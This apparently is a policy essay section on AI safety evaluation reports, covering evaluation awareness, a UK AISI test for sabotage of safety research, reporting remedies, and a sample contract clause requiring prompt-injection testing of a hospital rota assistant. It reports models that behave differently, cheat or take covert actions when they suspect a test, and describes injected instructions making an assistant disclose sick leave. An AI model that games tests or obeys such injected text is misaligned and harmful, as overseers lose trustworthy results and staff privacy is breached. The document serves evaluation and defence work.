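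Other results are mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% when it didn't. But the researchers found that mentioning a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected it was being tested and might be expected to refuse to pour a liquid, but it guessed that the testers wanted the liquid poured, and poured it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and other work in which it barely changed their answers.

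A test score may therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, and the reader cannot tell which without further tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) sensibly concludes that developers should narrow their safety claims when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. Alder could truthfully write that the assistant disclosed no records in 300 simulated attacks, but that would not justify claiming that it keeps records private.

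Developers have begun to report whether models recognize that they are being tested, but not always how this affects their behavior. In Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, signs of recognition inside the model were linked to a choice it made in 43% of test transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, objects that the card gives little idea of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers know only that they should trust the results less.

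According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the card, Anthropic left out the full results of one group of tests for an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often recognised the tests. This avoided a misleading number, but it also meant readers could not judge the results for themselves.

More realistic tests may help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could not reliably distinguish the simulated work from real use. Testers need records of real use to make and check such simulations, and the developer usually holds most of those records.

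### Four remedies

Fixed reporting fields are the easiest remedy. They let a reader compare two reports and see what is missing, and they stop a developer from quietly changing its method to improve a score, as some companies did with pollution estimates. A field for whether the model recognized that it was being tested would have let Anthropic publish the Haiku results with a warning. But fields cannot make a bad test sound. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

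Outside evaluators can find flawed or missing tests, but only with enough access. They can repeat some tests with just the public version of a model, but they need transcripts to notice a misconfigured test and records of real use to judge whether a test was realistic. For its September card, Anthropic gave outsiders versions of the model with and without training to refuse harmful requests. Such access still depends on the developer's permission, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. Evaluators are also few and expensive, so outside evaluation is better suited to the most serious risks than to every product that includes a chatbot.

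Confidential filing addresses the objection that a full report would help attackers or competitors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. A signed statement is essential because it shows outsiders that someone has at least opened the file. Without one, a regulator can leave a confidential SBOM unread for years and nobody outside would know.

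Liability for false statements, which SB 53 already imposes, discourages developers from lying or making claims they haven't checked. It does little about poor tests that are reported honestly, and it gives lawyers a reason to make every sentence vague. Fixed fields reduce that vagueness because an entry such as "300 attempts, safeguards on" is either true or false, which makes it much better suited to liability than a judgement such as "the risk is low".

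If a government could adopt only one remedy at first, fixed fields would be the best choice because they would make the other three work better. Evaluators would know which conditions to reproduce, developers would know what to include in a confidential filing, and courts would have a definite statement to examine. But fixed fields alone would be too weak for models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

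### Immature science and paperwork

One objection is that a mandate would fix requirements while the science is still changing. There is good evidence that it is changing quickly. peralice had recently written about models that kept cheating even when they were obviously in a test, and Fable 5.2 overturned this within four days. A test prescribed by law could soon become useless, and developers would still have to run it.

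The history of SBOMs partly supports the objection. The Cyber Resilience Act still accepts an SBOM that lists only top-level components. CISA has since raised that minimum, and the EU may have to amend the act to catch up. Section 524B is more flexible because the FDA can revise its guidance without new legislation. A law on evaluation reports could likewise require developers to describe their tests and let an agency update the required fields, perhaps every year.

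Reporting methods can improve after a mandate, as they did in company accounting. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission authority over accounting standards in 1934, when companies had wide discretion in how they reported their assets and debts. The rules became broader and more accurate over the following decades. But progress was slow and usually followed a scandal, and until 1963 companies did not have to disclose which accounting methods they used. AI developers release new models every few months, so an agency would have to revise its rules much faster than the accountants did.

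The objection that a mandate yields paperwork is harder to answer, because it has often been right. Most organisations in ENISA's survey had a gap between producing SBOMs and using them, and *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* describes disclosure rules that became "costly exercises in paper pushing". The same could easily happen with AI documents, since an official could file the cards that M-26-04 requires without reading them.

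Before officials demand a document, they should write down who will read it and what that person would do about a bad result. If they cannot answer, they should not ask for it. This would rule out some existing requests, and it might also rule out some worthwhile ones, because an unread report can still matter after an accident, when investigators want to know what the company knew. Developers should keep good records for that purpose, but not every agency needs to collect them.

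### A contract clause for an evaluation report

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs is buying WardPlan for one of its hospitals. Staff send messages to the rota assistant when they want to swap shifts. The department worries that somebody could hide an instruction in a message and make the assistant disclose a colleague's sick leave. It could put this clause in the contract:

1. Alder shall provide a current evaluation report before the hospital switches on the assistant, after any change to the assistant's model, instructions or tools, and upon request.
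2. Alder shall test the assistant with at least 300 different attacks. The report shall state the version tested, the safeguards and tools in use, the attacks, the scoring rule, the number that succeeded, and any signs that the assistant recognised the test.
3. Alder shall mark missing information as unknown or withheld. It shall give withheld information to an evaluator whom both parties accept, and include the evaluator's statement on whether it changes the result.
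4. The evaluator may inspect the transcripts, repeat any test on the hospital's version, and add attacks that Alder has not seen.
5. If more than 1% of attacks succeed in either set of tests, the hospital may disconnect the assistant from staff records and withhold payment for it until Alder corrects the fault.
6. Alder shall correct errors in the report within ten days. If Alder knowingly misstates a fact, it breaches the contract.

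The words "current" and "upon request" come from the contract terms that Vought suggested for SBOMs. The number of attacks matters because a test with too few attacks can miss a real fault. If 1% of attacks work, the chance that 100 independent attacks all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 attacks, that chance falls to about 5%. The attacks also have to be different, since 300 rewordings of one trick would mostly test the same weakness. Anthropic's omitted Haiku tests had a similar limitation because they were many variants of three scenarios.

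The clause specifies the minimum content, but only for this contract. If every hospital wrote its own version, Alder would face conflicting requirements, as it may already with SBOMs. GSA could reduce these conflicts by offering one version to all agencies.

The test results are fairly easy to produce because Alder can fill a test copy of WardPlan with invented staff records. A program can then send the attacks and search each reply for an invented detail, so no expert has to score the replies. A person would still have to read some of them, because the assistant might reveal that a nurse was ill without copying the record.

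The hospital can act on what it reads, because it can disconnect the assistant the same day and still use the rest of WardPlan. The evaluator checks the document against the product without exposing Alder's secrets. A buyer with enough bargaining power can insist on the clause without waiting for a triggering event, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

The clause does not meet the condition of a lasting legal basis, because the duty ends with the contract and the next contracting officer may leave it out. The clause also depends on Fernhill's developer if Alder reaches the underlying model over the internet. The developer could change the model without announcing it, and Alder would not know that it owed the hospital a new report. Alder would need a promise of advance notice of changes in its own contract with the developer.

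The same clause would work badly for a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The hospital could do nothing useful with the results, scoring would require scarce experts, and Alder should not have the test questions. The results have to go to a public authority with the expertise to judge them and the power to delay a release.
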